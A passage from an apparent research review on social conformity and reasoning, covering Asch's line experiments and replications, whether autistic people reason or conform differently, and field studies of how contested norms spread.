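Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to make an effort and to stop giving answers just to support their side. Thaler did this in the experiment with True News and Fake News, and people still trusted messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more. Judging those messages took no arithmetic, so avoiding effort is a less likely explanation for this bias than for the bias with the tables. Because Thaler paid everyone, the experiment shows that some bias remains when people are paid, but not how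 much payment removes. To measure that, researchers would have to pay some people and not others for the same judgments.

None of these experiments gives people a reflective style. A deadline makes people think less than usual, and the weak effect of the reason prompt suggests that making them think more than usual may not have the opposite effect. In the headline experiment, Bago and colleagues found that people with high CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones even in their seven-second answers, and that extra time increased this advantage. High scorers may have learned over the years which sources and stories to distrust, and a prompt at the start of a survey can't supply that knowledge.

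## Conformity experiments

Almost everyone in the experiments described so far judged evidence on their own, usually on a screen. In ordinary life, people also hear what others think and may follow them. Psychologists have studied this since the early twentieth century. At first, they told people what a majority or some experts thought, then asked them for their opinions again. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch used questions with an obvious right answer, so that he could attribute most of the mistakes to the group's influence.

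### Asch's lines

Asch (1956) described his main experiment in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A student joined about eight others in a classroom, supposedly to test how well people judge lengths. The experimenter put up a card with one line and a card with three, and each student in turn called out which of the three matched the single line. The answer was plain. For example, when the single line was 3 inches long, the choices were 3, 3¾ and 4¼ inches.

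All the other students were working for Asch. They gave right answers in the first two rounds, but in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong one. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone before he spoke.

Asch tested 123 men at three colleges. In the 12 rounds where the group was wrong, the men gave wrong answers 36.8 percent of the time. When 37 other students wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, they were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

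Participants varied widely around the average. Of the 123, 29 never yielded, while 35 yielded in eight or more of the 12 rounds, including six who yielded every time. So 76 percent went along with the group at least once, and 95 percent defied it at least once. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Griggs checked 20 recent textbooks and found that 16 gave the 76 percent figure and none gave the 95 percent figure.

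Asch interviewed the students afterwards and found that their answers had often differed from what they believed. Some who never yielded had come to think the group was right, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Some who yielded decided their own eyes were at fault, while others saw the lines correctly throughout but couldn't bear to stand out. One student who yielded ten times said he had also marked Dewey on a student election ballot, although he preferred Truman, because he expected Dewey to win.

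### Allies and written answers

Asch varied the experiment to find out what gave the group its influence. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports the figures for groups of different sizes and for participants who had an ally.

| Situation | Wrong answers when the group was wrong |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
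| An ally who always gives the right answer | About a quarter as many as without the ally |
| An ally who gives an even worse answer than the group | 9% |
| Answering in writing while the group answers aloud | 12.5% |

Adding opponents beyond three made little difference, but a single ally greatly weakened the group's influence. Even an ally whose answer was further from the truth than the group's reduced its influence. This may be because participants who see the group disagree take its answer less seriously as evidence, or because they feel less embarrassed about disagreeing too. When an ally joined the majority after six rounds, participants began to yield about as often as people who had never had one. When the ally instead left for an appointment with the dean, participants' errors rose less.

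Written answers are better evidence of what people privately believed. The experimenter asked fourteen students who arrived "late" to write their answers down while the others continued aloud. They made about a third as many errors as students who had to speak, and none yielded in more than six rounds. This suggests that much of the yielding was compliance, meaning agreement in public only. But the group was small, and all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with everyone else's, so their answers were not fully private.

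### Separating evidence from approval

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard thought that Asch's students faced both informational influence, because the group's answer was evidence about the lines, and normative influence, because disagreeing risked ridicule. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), they tried to change the normative influence without changing the informational influence.

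The experiment included 101 students at New York University. Some sat with three actors, much as in Asch's experiment. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while lights showed them what three other participants had supposedly chosen. Each student went through the lines twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. Across both rounds, the others appeared to give a wrong answer 24 times. Some students also wrote down their own answer before learning what the others had chosen.

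| Situation | Average wrong answers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Behind partitions | 5.9 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on an erasable pad | 3.9 |
| Behind partitions, after writing an answer on a signed sheet | 1.4 |
| Face to face, after writing an answer on a signed sheet | 2.5 |

The partitions removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people also conform because they take others' judgments as evidence. However, they admitted that many participants did not realise their answers were anonymous, so some may still have worried about what the others thought.

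Deutsch and Gerard offered a pair of theatre tickets to each member of the five most accurate groups, so a wrong answer hurt the whole group's chances. Yet people in groups competing for the prize made twice as many errors as people in groups that weren't. Seven of the 15 said they had felt an obligation to the other members, which is why Deutsch and Gerard count this as normative influence. But people might also have trusted the others' answers more because they thought the prize made the others look more carefully, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

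Writing an answer down first had the clearest effect, cutting errors by about a third even on an erasable pad that nobody else would see. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that people then felt some pressure to be consistent with their own judgment. The pad also kept them from misremembering what they had first thought.

### The results of 133 experiments

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used line-judgment tasks like Asch's, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people went along with the group 29 percent of the time, with a range from 0 to 60 percent. In the closest copies of Asch's 1956 experiment, the rate was 25 percent, well below the original.

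In the 97 experiments from the United States, conformity had fallen since the 1950s. Adjusted for differences in method, the effect shrank by about 0.08 standard deviations per decade, from an average of about 0.9. Women yielded somewhat more than men. People also yielded more in countries where surveys showed that people tend to put their family's or group's goals above their own.

In the American experiments, people yielded less to a majority of outsiders than to a majority of people like themselves. Both kinds of influence could explain this, since people may care more about their own group's approval and may also trust its judgment more. Bond and Smith also expected people to yield less when the majority would not learn their answers, but found no significant difference. If people yielded only because they feared disapproval, hiding their answers should have made a large difference. This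 is weak evidence, though, because only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers, and those experiments differed from the rest in other ways.

### Payment and politics

Asch's students lost nothing by misjudging a line, so some may have gone along with the group because the answer didn't matter to them. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested this with 210 students at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202. Each student sat with five actors who gave a wrong answer in six of ten rounds. Half of the students, chosen at random, earned one Swiss franc for every right answer.

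When the group was wrong, unpaid students were also wrong 33 percent of the time and paid students 25 percent. Out of six answers, unpaid students got an average of 1.97 wrong and paid students 1.47, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .03). Some students therefore yielded because being right was worth little to them, but most of the conformity remained with payment. The reward was only a franc, and a larger one might have reduced the errors further.

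Paying people for accuracy can increase conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman, in which 90 people had to identify men they had seen. A cash prize for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In an online trivia quiz by Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson, paying for correct answers made people choose the most popular answer more often. Both results make sense if people use others as a source of information. Following the group may help people who can't see the answer themselves, but those who can see it gain nothing from following a group that is wrong.

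Franzen and Mader then had the actors answer five political questions aloud, and randomly varied whether they all said yes or all said no. When the group said yes, 72 percent of participants said trade unions should have more power, compared with 29 percent when the group said no. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

This shows that groups can influence what people say about politics, but not that anyone changed their mind, because nobody answered again in private. The questions were also moderate and general, and Franzen and Mader suspect that many students had rarely thought about them. People may be much harder to influence on issues tied to their identity. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) used a local political issue and a real discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. Of those who joined the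 discussion, 38 percent changed their stated opinion, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information that contradicted it. The study had just 58 participants, and discussion exposes people to arguments as well as pressure.

### Who yields

Asch thought that the differences between students reflected their characters, but admitted that the experiment could not show this. The students did behave consistently. When 11 of them judged thin lines and then thick ones, the number of times each yielded in the two parts correlated at .75. But this consistency may not reflect a stable trait, because people may stick with whatever they did first. Deutsch and Gerard found that participants who began with the harder task of judging from memory made 5.7 errors over the whole session, while those who began with the lines in view made 4.1. The order seems to have affected how much they yielded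 later.

Franzen and Mader measured several traits that might explain the differences:

- Intelligence, measured with six visual puzzles, did not significantly predict how often people yielded. Men who solved more puzzles seemed to yield less, but the difference from women could easily be chance.
- Self-esteem made no significant difference.
- The need for other people's approval made no significant difference overall. Women with a greater need for it yielded slightly more.
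- Of the five broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure, only openness to new ideas and experiences mattered, and open people yielded less.

Franzen and Mader say other researchers must replicate the openness result before anyone relies on it, because the experiment measured each personality trait with only two questions. With 202 people, chance can also move a correlation by about .14 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed modest links with the other traits.

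Earlier studies also disagree with each other. In 1955, Richard Crutchfield found that people whom the research staff rated as more intellectually competent conformed less. Later researchers used school grades instead, and one team found the same pattern while another found none. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment by Spee Kosloff and colleagues in which openness did not predict conformity, while women who were agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable conformed more. But participants were rating unfunny cartoons in front of others, and calling a bad joke funny may be ordinary politeness. The experiment may therefore have identified polite people, who are not necessarily the people who would doubt their own perception.

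There is little evidence on whether cognitive style affects conformity. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* reports that, when people had to choose quickly, a label showing an algorithm's recommendation increased conformity by 21.4 percentage points among people with low scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Among high scorers the increase was only 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. Need for cognition showed a similar but weaker pattern.

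One would expect this if reflective people check a suggestion before they accept it. But following a label differs from giving in to a room full of people because nobody is there to disapprove, so the result isn't evidence about normative influence. It also doesn't show that low scorers were wrong to follow the label, since a recommendation can be useful to someone who has little time. Franzen and Mader measured neither the CRT nor actively open-minded thinking (AOT), so their experiment can't show whether reflective or open-minded people are better at resisting a group.

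A few people who never conform can also lower a group's average conformity. In *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, autistic participants conformed less on a dot-counting task because of one such subgroup.

### When following others is good reasoning

Whether yielding is a mistake depends on what the group's agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose that Carla and three friends each guess which of two bridges is longer. Each of them is right 70 percent of the time on questions like this, and all three friends disagree with Carla. If they judged independently, there are two possibilities:

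- Carla is wrong and all three friends are right: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.1029.
- Carla is right and all three friends are wrong: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0189.

The probability that the friends are right is therefore 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 0.84, and Carla should change her mind.

If only one friend made a judgment and the other two copied it, the three answers provide no more evidence than one. Carla is wrong and the friend is right with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the reverse is equally likely. When they disagree, the probability that the friends are right is therefore 0.50, so Carla has no reason to switch. If just one of the three copied, the probability is 0.70.

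Asch's students faced a similar problem. Several suspected that the others were following the first man to speak. A student who was sure of this should have given the group's answer no more weight than his own. But a student who thought the others were judging the lines independently had strong evidence that he was wrong, because people rarely misjudge such lines and seven or eight people would hardly ever make the same mistake. So some students who yielded may have been reasoning well from a false assumption about the others.

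Carla should also report her own first judgment, even though she should believe her friends' answer. If she announces their answer as her own, a fifth friend, Dan, who has no opinion, will hear four people agree. If Dan thinks all four judged independently, he will be about 97 percent sure they are right. If Carla had reported her first judgment, Dan would have heard three against one and been about 84 percent sure, which is what the evidence supports. Asch similarly wrote that consensus in a society is productive only if each person contributes from their own experience and insight.

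### Levy's defence of deference

The philosopher Neil Levy extends this kind of reasoning to people who reject the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change, evolution and vaccines. Levy used to think otherwise, but concluded during the covid lockdowns that these beliefs come from "rational agents responding appropriately to evidence".

According to a review of *Bad Beliefs*, Levy argues that the evidence on a question like climate change is so large and complicated that nobody, not even a scientist, can assess all of it. Everyone therefore has to rely on other people for most of what they believe. When people in one's community believe something, that is itself evidence for it, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. So a person who doubts climate change because everyone around them doubts it may be using the same sensible method as a person who accepts it because everyone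 around them does, although the people around the doubter are mistaken.

The philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield object that Levy conflates whether a person responds rationally to evidence with whether a group succeeds in finding the truth. The distinction matters because a habit of copying might serve a community well over many generations without giving each member a good reason for each belief they copy. Levy (2025) replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*.

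A community's agreement is strong evidence only if its members reached their views separately and would have said something different if the facts were different. If ten neighbours all heard a claim from the same podcaster, their agreement is about as much evidence as the podcaster's word alone. And if Kahan is right that people in some groups lose friends for accepting climate science, members may reject it in public whatever they privately think, which would make their agreement nearly worthless as evidence. Normative influence therefore weakens the case for following a group, even for someone who only wants the truth.

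Levy's defenders can answer that ordinary people can't easily tell whether their neighbours judged independently, and that it is reasonable to trust people who have proved reliable about other things. This is a good defence of someone who has heard only one side. It is less convincing for someone who knows what the experts say but trusts another source because they prefer its conclusion. Their choice of source is a form of motivated reasoning, even though they then defer to it sensibly.

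### Yielding about lines and favouring one's own side

Asch's students had no reason to want one line to be longer than another. Their only motives were social, such as not wanting to look foolish. A partisan reading about gun control may have those motives too, but usually also wants a particular answer. Asch's participants could resist the group by trusting what they already thought, which helps when the question is about a line in plain view. A partisan who does the same with an unwelcome study will ignore it.

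Someone who never yields to strangers may therefore be either more or less biased than average. In the study by Hubeny and colleagues, people with a strong need to belong were, if anything, slightly less biased about politics and vaccines. This is only a hint, because a questionnaire about belonging doesn't measure how someone acts when a whole room disagrees.

Franzen and Mader used students who didn't know the actors, and ask whether friends would exert more pressure or make dissent easier. Asch's results don't answer this. Participants yielded 33 percent of the time at the college where they most often knew others in the group, compared with 43 and 39 percent at the other two. These differences could be due to chance, and the colleges also differed in wealth and schooling.

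Asch wanted to know whether the same people stay independent in situations "which differ in content and structure". A direct test of whether this independence extends to motivated reasoning would run people through the line experiment and, weeks later, measure how much they favour claims that suit their side over claims that threaten it. If people who yielded about lines also showed more of this bias, a general tendency to go along with others might explain part of partisan bias. If the two scores were reliable but unrelated, teaching people to stand up to a group would be unlikely to make them fairer to evidence.

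## Comparisons of autistic and non-autistic people

Some psychologists think that autistic people rely less on intuition than others do, and that groups influence them less. If these psychologists are right, and either trait protects people from bias, autistic people should be less biased on average.

Autism is a developmental condition. Autistic people communicate and interact with others differently from most people, and often have intense interests or fixed routines, but they vary a great deal. Clinicians diagnose autism from a person's behaviour and childhood history. Researchers also use the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire with 50 items such as "I find social situations easy." Anyone can take it. Scores run from 0 to 50, and higher scores mean more autistic traits.

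### The dual-process account

According to the dual-process account of autism, autistic people deliberate more than others and use intuition less. Brosnan, Lewton and Ashwin (2016), in *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum*, gave the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to 17 autistic young men at a university summer school and to 18 male first-year students. The autistic men solved 2.0 problems on average and the students 1.1. The autistic men also gave the tempting wrong answer half as often. They described themselves as less intuitive on a questionnaire, although six of them did not fill it in.

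Brosnan and Ashwin (2023), in *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum*, compared 74 autistic young people with 132 others and put some of them under time pressure. Morsanyi and Hamilton (2023), in *The Development of Intuitive and Analytic Thinking in Autism*, report that the autistic group did better with or without time pressure, which lowered both groups' scores by a similar amount.

*Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder* (Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli, 2021) reviews research on judgment and decisions and concludes that autistic people are more objective and less biased than others. The Transmitter's *Rational beings* describes an experiment that supporters of this view often cite. People received $50 and could either keep $20 or take a gamble with a 40 percent chance of keeping all $50. The researchers sometimes described the sure option as losing $30 instead.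 Non-autistic people gambled more when the sure option was described as a loss, while the wording had less effect on autistic people.

This is evidence of consistency, but the participants had no opinion to defend. Someone who isn't swayed by the wording of a gamble may still find fault with a study because they dislike its conclusion.

Other evidence for the account is contradictory. In the beads task, people see beads from one of two jars with different mixtures of colours and decide which jar the beads came from. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* (Bastan, Beck and Surtees, 2024) describes one study in which autistic adolescents asked for more beads than others before deciding, and another in which autistic adults asked for fewer and decided after a single bead in half of the trials. Only the study of adults matched the groups on cognitive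 ability.

### What happens when the groups have equal ability

CRT scores depend heavily on maths and general ability, but neither of the studies that found higher scores among autistic people matched the groups on ability. Morsanyi and Hamilton point out that autism is several times more common among maths undergraduates than among students of law, medicine or social science, so the autistic participants may have known more maths. In 2017, Brosnan's team matched groups on non-verbal intelligence. The autistic group did not solve significantly more problems, though they still gave fewer of the tempting wrong answers.

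In the largest test, *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (Taylor, Farmer and colleagues, 2022) compared 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic adults, closely matched on age, sex and ability, on seven CRT problems with numbers and ten without. In one of the verbal problems, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are called Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and people have to name the fifth. Many say Nunu, but the answer is Mary.

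On average, the autistic group solved 0.16 more number problems and 0.49 fewer verbal problems than the non-autistic group, and chance could easily explain both differences. The true advantage on the number problems is unlikely to be above 0.61 out of seven, or about 9 percent. The advantage was 29 percent in Brosnan and colleagues' study of young men.

Differences in ability can confound these comparisons. In another of Taylor and colleagues' samples, of 397 people from the general population, those with more autistic traits did slightly better on the number problems (a correlation of .14), but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for ability.

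Taylor and colleagues recruited participants online and relied on their own accounts of their diagnoses, although they asked for details such as who had made the diagnosis. As a check, they compared 130 diagnosed people who scored at least 32 on the trait questionnaire with 130 non-autistic people who scored below 26. In this comparison, the autistic group's advantage was 0.45 on the number problems, which could still be due to chance, and 0.02 on the verbal problems. Any advantage autistic people have on these tests is therefore probably small and limited to problems with numbers.

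Smaller studies with matched groups found similar results. Morsanyi and Hamilton recruited autistic and non-autistic adults from the same university courses, and adolescents from the same schools. Autistic adults solved 62 percent of the CRT problems and non-autistic adults solved 59 percent. Among adolescents, the figures were 24 and 21 percent. Bastan and colleagues found that autistic people gave significantly more of the tempting wrong answers.

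| Study | Autistic people | Others | Matched on ability? | Who solved more CRT problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosnan and colleagues | 17 | 18 | No | The autistic group |
| Brosnan and Ashwin | 74 | 132 | No | The autistic group |
| Taylor and colleagues | 200 | 200 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Morsanyi and Hamilton, adolescents | 28 | 50 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Morsanyi and Hamilton, adults | 26 | 27 | Yes | No clear difference |
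| Bastan and colleagues | 24 | 24 | Yes | The others, but not significantly (*p* = .065) |

A study with about 25 people in each group has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The small studies could therefore have missed a moderate difference, so the case against the dual-process account rests mainly on Taylor and colleagues. Finding enough autistic participants is hard. *Academic anxiety and cognitive reflection in neurodivergence* (Mahak, Malone and colleagues, 2025) included 704 neurodivergent students from several countries, with conditions such as dyslexia or ADHD, but only 16 of them were autistic.

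### Why autistic people call themselves less intuitive

Across studies, autistic people do rate their own intuition lower than non-autistic people rate theirs. On a scale from 20 to 100, the gap was about 8 points in Taylor and colleagues' comparison and about 15 points in Bastan and colleagues'. Yet the autistic participants in Bastan and colleagues' study gave more intuitive answers on the CRT than the non-autistic participants did.

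The questionnaire may be partly responsible. Someone who finds people hard to read may disagree with items such as "I trust my initial feelings about people" without being any more analytical about numbers or evidence. Taylor and colleagues add that autistic people may see themselves as logical because others so often describe them that way. Autistic people may also really use intuition less in fast conversations, which an untimed puzzle can't test. In any case, a researcher who used only the questionnaire would wrongly expect autistic people to do better on the CRT.

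### Conformity in children and adults

The evidence on conformity is more mixed. *Social conformity and autism spectrum disorder* (Yafai, Verrier and Reidy, 2013) adapted Asch's line experiment for 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children aged 6 to 11, matched on age, sex, numeracy and literacy. Each child looked at pictures of things like giraffes and ladders, and said which of three pictures was the same size as a fourth. The researcher told the child which picture "most people" chose, instead of using actors to give answers. This was wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds.

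On average, the autistic children went along with the wrong answer 0.8 times and the non-autistic children 4.7 times. This difference is unlikely to be chance, even with so few children, and it remained when the researchers left out those who had suspected a trick. But the only other person in the room was an adult who had just named an answer, so the non-autistic children may have been deferring to the adult and not to the majority.

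*Social Conformity in Autism* (Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues, 2018) found no such difference between 22 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. Participants studied a list of words, then took a memory test alone. In a second test, they saw answers that supposedly came from four other people in their session. For some words that a participant had got right the first time, all four answers were wrong.

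Autistic participants then gave the wrong answer 66 percent of the time, and non-autistic participants 59 percent. Some of these errors were ordinary forgetting, because even when they saw no one else's answers, autistic participants changed right answers to wrong ones 30 percent of the time and non-autistic participants 24 percent. Subtracting these rates leaves about 36 percentage points of conformity in the autistic group and 35 in the non-autistic group.

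The researchers then told everyone that the other people's answers had been random, and tested them a third time. They counted an earlier error as private conformity if the person repeated it, and as public conformity if the person went back to the right answer. The rate of private conformity was 28 percent in the autistic group and 27 percent in the non-autistic group. The rates of public conformity were 38 and 32 percent, a difference well within chance. This is fairly good evidence that autistic adults aren't immune to other people's influence. It is weaker evidence that they conform exactly as much as non-autistic adults, because the groups were small and the margin of error on the comparison is about 13 points.

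In 1994, Dermot Bowler and Karen Worley ran the closest replication of Asch's experiment with autistic adults, using four actors who called out wrong answers. Later papers describe their results differently. Yafai and colleagues write that adults with Asperger syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, conformed less than the comparison groups, while Lazzaro and colleagues write that the groups conformed at similar rates.

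*Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* reports figures that help explain the disagreement. All 17 people in the comparison groups yielded at least once, but only four of the eight people with Asperger syndrome did. The paper reports that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 times, so the significance test probably compared something else, such as how often each person yielded. The experiment is tentative evidence that autistic adults yield less, because it included only eight of them.

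### Ignoring useful information

*Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism* tested the hypothesis that autistic people care less about approval than non-autistic people but are just as willing to learn from others. Thirty autistic and 30 non-autistic adults did one task for each kind of influence. In the first, they rated T-shirt designs, saw what others supposedly thought, and later rated the designs again. In the second, they estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, saw other people's average estimate, and could revise their own. They earned money for accuracy in the second task.

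The results were the opposite of what the researchers expected. Autistic people moved towards the group's T-shirt ratings about as much as non-autistic people did, but revised their dot estimates less. Nine of the 30 autistic participants never revised an estimate, compared with one of the 30 non-autistic participants. Without those nine, the two groups conformed about equally, although removing the lowest scorers from only one group was bound to narrow the gap.

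The other people's estimates were useful evidence, because the computer always set them within 20 dots of the true number. The autistic group's first estimates were less accurate than the non-autistic group's, so they had more to gain from revising, and they ended up earning less. A researcher who counted every refusal to conform as independent thinking would have given the highest scores to the people who ignored the most useful evidence.

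It is less clear that the T-shirt task measured a wish for approval. Nobody else was present, and people may take others' ratings as a hint about which designs are good. The researchers suggest that autistic participants may have been camouflaging (hiding their differences to fit in) without changing their tastes, but they didn't test this.

Age might explain why autistic children resisted the majority while autistic adults mostly didn't. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that adults may have learned to conform as a social strategy. But the children and adults did different tasks, which might also explain the difference. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, other people's choices between money now and more money later also influenced autistic and non-autistic adults equally.

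### Autistic traits in people without a diagnosis

Autistic volunteers are hard to recruit in large numbers, so some researchers use a questionnaire to measure autistic traits in students instead. McKernan, Kopec and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals with Higher Levels of Autistic Traits Are Less Susceptible to Social Conformity*, asked 40 undergraduates whether squares made of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The students first saw answers that supposedly came from other people, and the majority was right 80 percent of the time. Students with more autistic traits were less accurate on the hardest squares (a correlation of −.37). McKernan and colleagues take this to mean that these students relied less on the majority's answers, but the students may just have found the colours harder to tell apart.

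In *Autistic traits, adolescence, and anti-social peer pressure*, Verrier, Halton and Robinson (2020) asked 132 adolescents, 65 of them autistic, what they would do in ten situations, such as choosing between studying for an exam and going to a concert with a friend. Those with more autistic traits chose to go along with friends less often, but adolescents diagnosed with autism went along about as often as the others, in 19 percent of the situations compared with 21 percent. The trait questionnaire had a reliability of only .57 in this sample. The answers may also reflect more than resistance to pressure, since someone may refuse a cigarette because they dislike smoking or breaking rules.

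Using traits as a substitute for autism has a more general problem. In Taylor and colleagues' comparison, 82 percent of autistic people scored at least 26 on the questionnaire, as did 15 percent of non-autistic people. Morsanyi and Hamilton cite an estimate that about 1 in 36 people is autistic. On these figures, only about one in seven people who score 26 or more would be autistic, so a study of high-scoring students would mostly include non-autistic people who are, for example, shy or attentive to detail.

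### No test of motivated reasoning

None of these studies measured motivated reasoning. The closest is Bastan and colleagues' other task, in which people read pairs of short stories and judged which of two children was better or worse. Some stories described a child with a good character who behaved badly, or the reverse. Autistic and non-autistic people relied on the child's behaviour about equally often. But the participants had no reason to favour either child, so the task can't show how they would judge evidence about immigration or gun control.

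A direct test would need many people with known opinions to judge welcome and unwelcome evidence. If researchers gave each of 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic people a single table like Kahan's, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' partisan gaps would be about 20 points. The whole gap in Stagnaro and colleagues' study was 9 points, so the experiment would probably miss the difference between the groups even if autistic people had no partisan bias at all.

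Bias scores based on many claims would work much better. In Hubeny and colleagues' study of political headlines, the average bias was 0.66 and the standard deviation was 0.70. With 200 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, less than a third of the average bias. With 24 in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.6, which would mean that autistic people had almost no bias. They would also need to measure how much each person cared about the issues.

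## Field studies of how people adopt contested social norms

A contested social norm is a changing rule about how people should behave on which a society is divided, such as the rule that people should not eat meat from factory farms. Social norms spread over months or years and people care about them, whereas laboratory experiments on conformity usually last an hour or less and mostly concern things like the length of a line.

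Two students might stop eating meat in the same term for different reasons. One has read an argument against factory farming and can't answer it. The other has moved in with vegetarians and is tired of being the only one who eats meat. They would give the same answers in a survey, and after a year the second student may be able to recite the first one's argument. How each student came to accept the norm doesn't determine whether it is right, because people can reason carefully from false premises, and a group that someone joins for company may have good reasons for what it does.

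### Norms that few people privately accept

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought other students were. On average, students thought they were more uncomfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Students as a whole can't be more uncomfortable than the average student, so they must have overestimated how much their peers approved. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately doubt a norm but think the others accept it. Students can easily make this mistake because they see each other drinking but rarely hear each other's doubts.

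Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. Some of the men may have become sincerely comfortable with heavy drinking because they thought most other students were. The researchers did not control what students believed about their peers, so something else about a semester at college could explain the change.

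A later experiment by Prentice and a colleague is better evidence that the mistaken belief affects how much students drink. Some first-year students discussed how students misjudge each other's opinions of drinking, and others discussed how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

People may also hide an opinion deliberately. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that it can keep an unpopular norm in place for years and then let it collapse in days. In Kuran's account, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. Suppose ten colleagues privately reject a rule at work, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks out unprompted, which is enough for the second, and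 so on until all ten have spoken. If the second colleague's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first ever speaks, and the group seems to accept a rule that all ten privately reject.

Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. The explanation is hard to test, because nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance, and after a sudden change, one can almost always find thresholds that fit it.

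Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people in strongly Republican states a bonus for letting the researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. People were less willing to accept if they expected a researcher to learn of their choice. This difference disappeared among people who had first been told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. Learning that a view was popular seems to have made people more willing to admit to holding it.

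### What a court ruling changed

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the ruling. People's own opinions did not shift, but they thought other Americans had become more supportive. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, this jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in people's personal support over the previous 15 years and occurred among both liberals and conservatives.

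Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment before the ruling, which ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* describes. More than 1,600 people read an article saying that the court would probably rule either for or against same-sex marriage. People who expected a favourable ruling thought that the public was more supportive. They also expressed more support themselves, unlike the people in the survey.

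The two results are hard to reconcile. People in the experiment gave their opinions just after being told what to expect, so some may have given the answers that seemed to be called for. The survey had no comparison group because the ruling applied to the whole country, and its five months may have been too short for attitudes to follow the perceived norm. Both studies show that an institution can change what people think others accept. It may be sensible for people to infer this from a ruling, since judges may have a good idea of where public opinion is going.

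Pressure from an institution can also push attitudes the other way. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study by the psychologist Eric Hehman and others, which found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves. According to Inverse, bias had been falling in the 15 states that had not done so, but rose after the Supreme Court's decision. Hehman said he could not explain the rise from the data, and suspected it had since levelled off. States did not adopt these laws at random, so growing acceptance may have led to the laws as well as resulted from them.

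### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Philosophy classes are a good place to study how reasons affect people, because students read and discuss arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read and discussed an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other read and discussed an article about giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

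The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. But the instructors of the meat classes were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, and many students had watched a film with footage from factory farms, so students might have been responding to the argument, the film or the instructor.

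Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these by using mostly non-vegetarian instructors and showing the film in only half the classes. They compared receipts for 113 students who took the classes with receipts for 226 who did not.

| Students | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| No class on meat | 30.7% | 30.4% |
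| Reading and discussion | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Reading, discussion and film | 29.6% | 20.9% |

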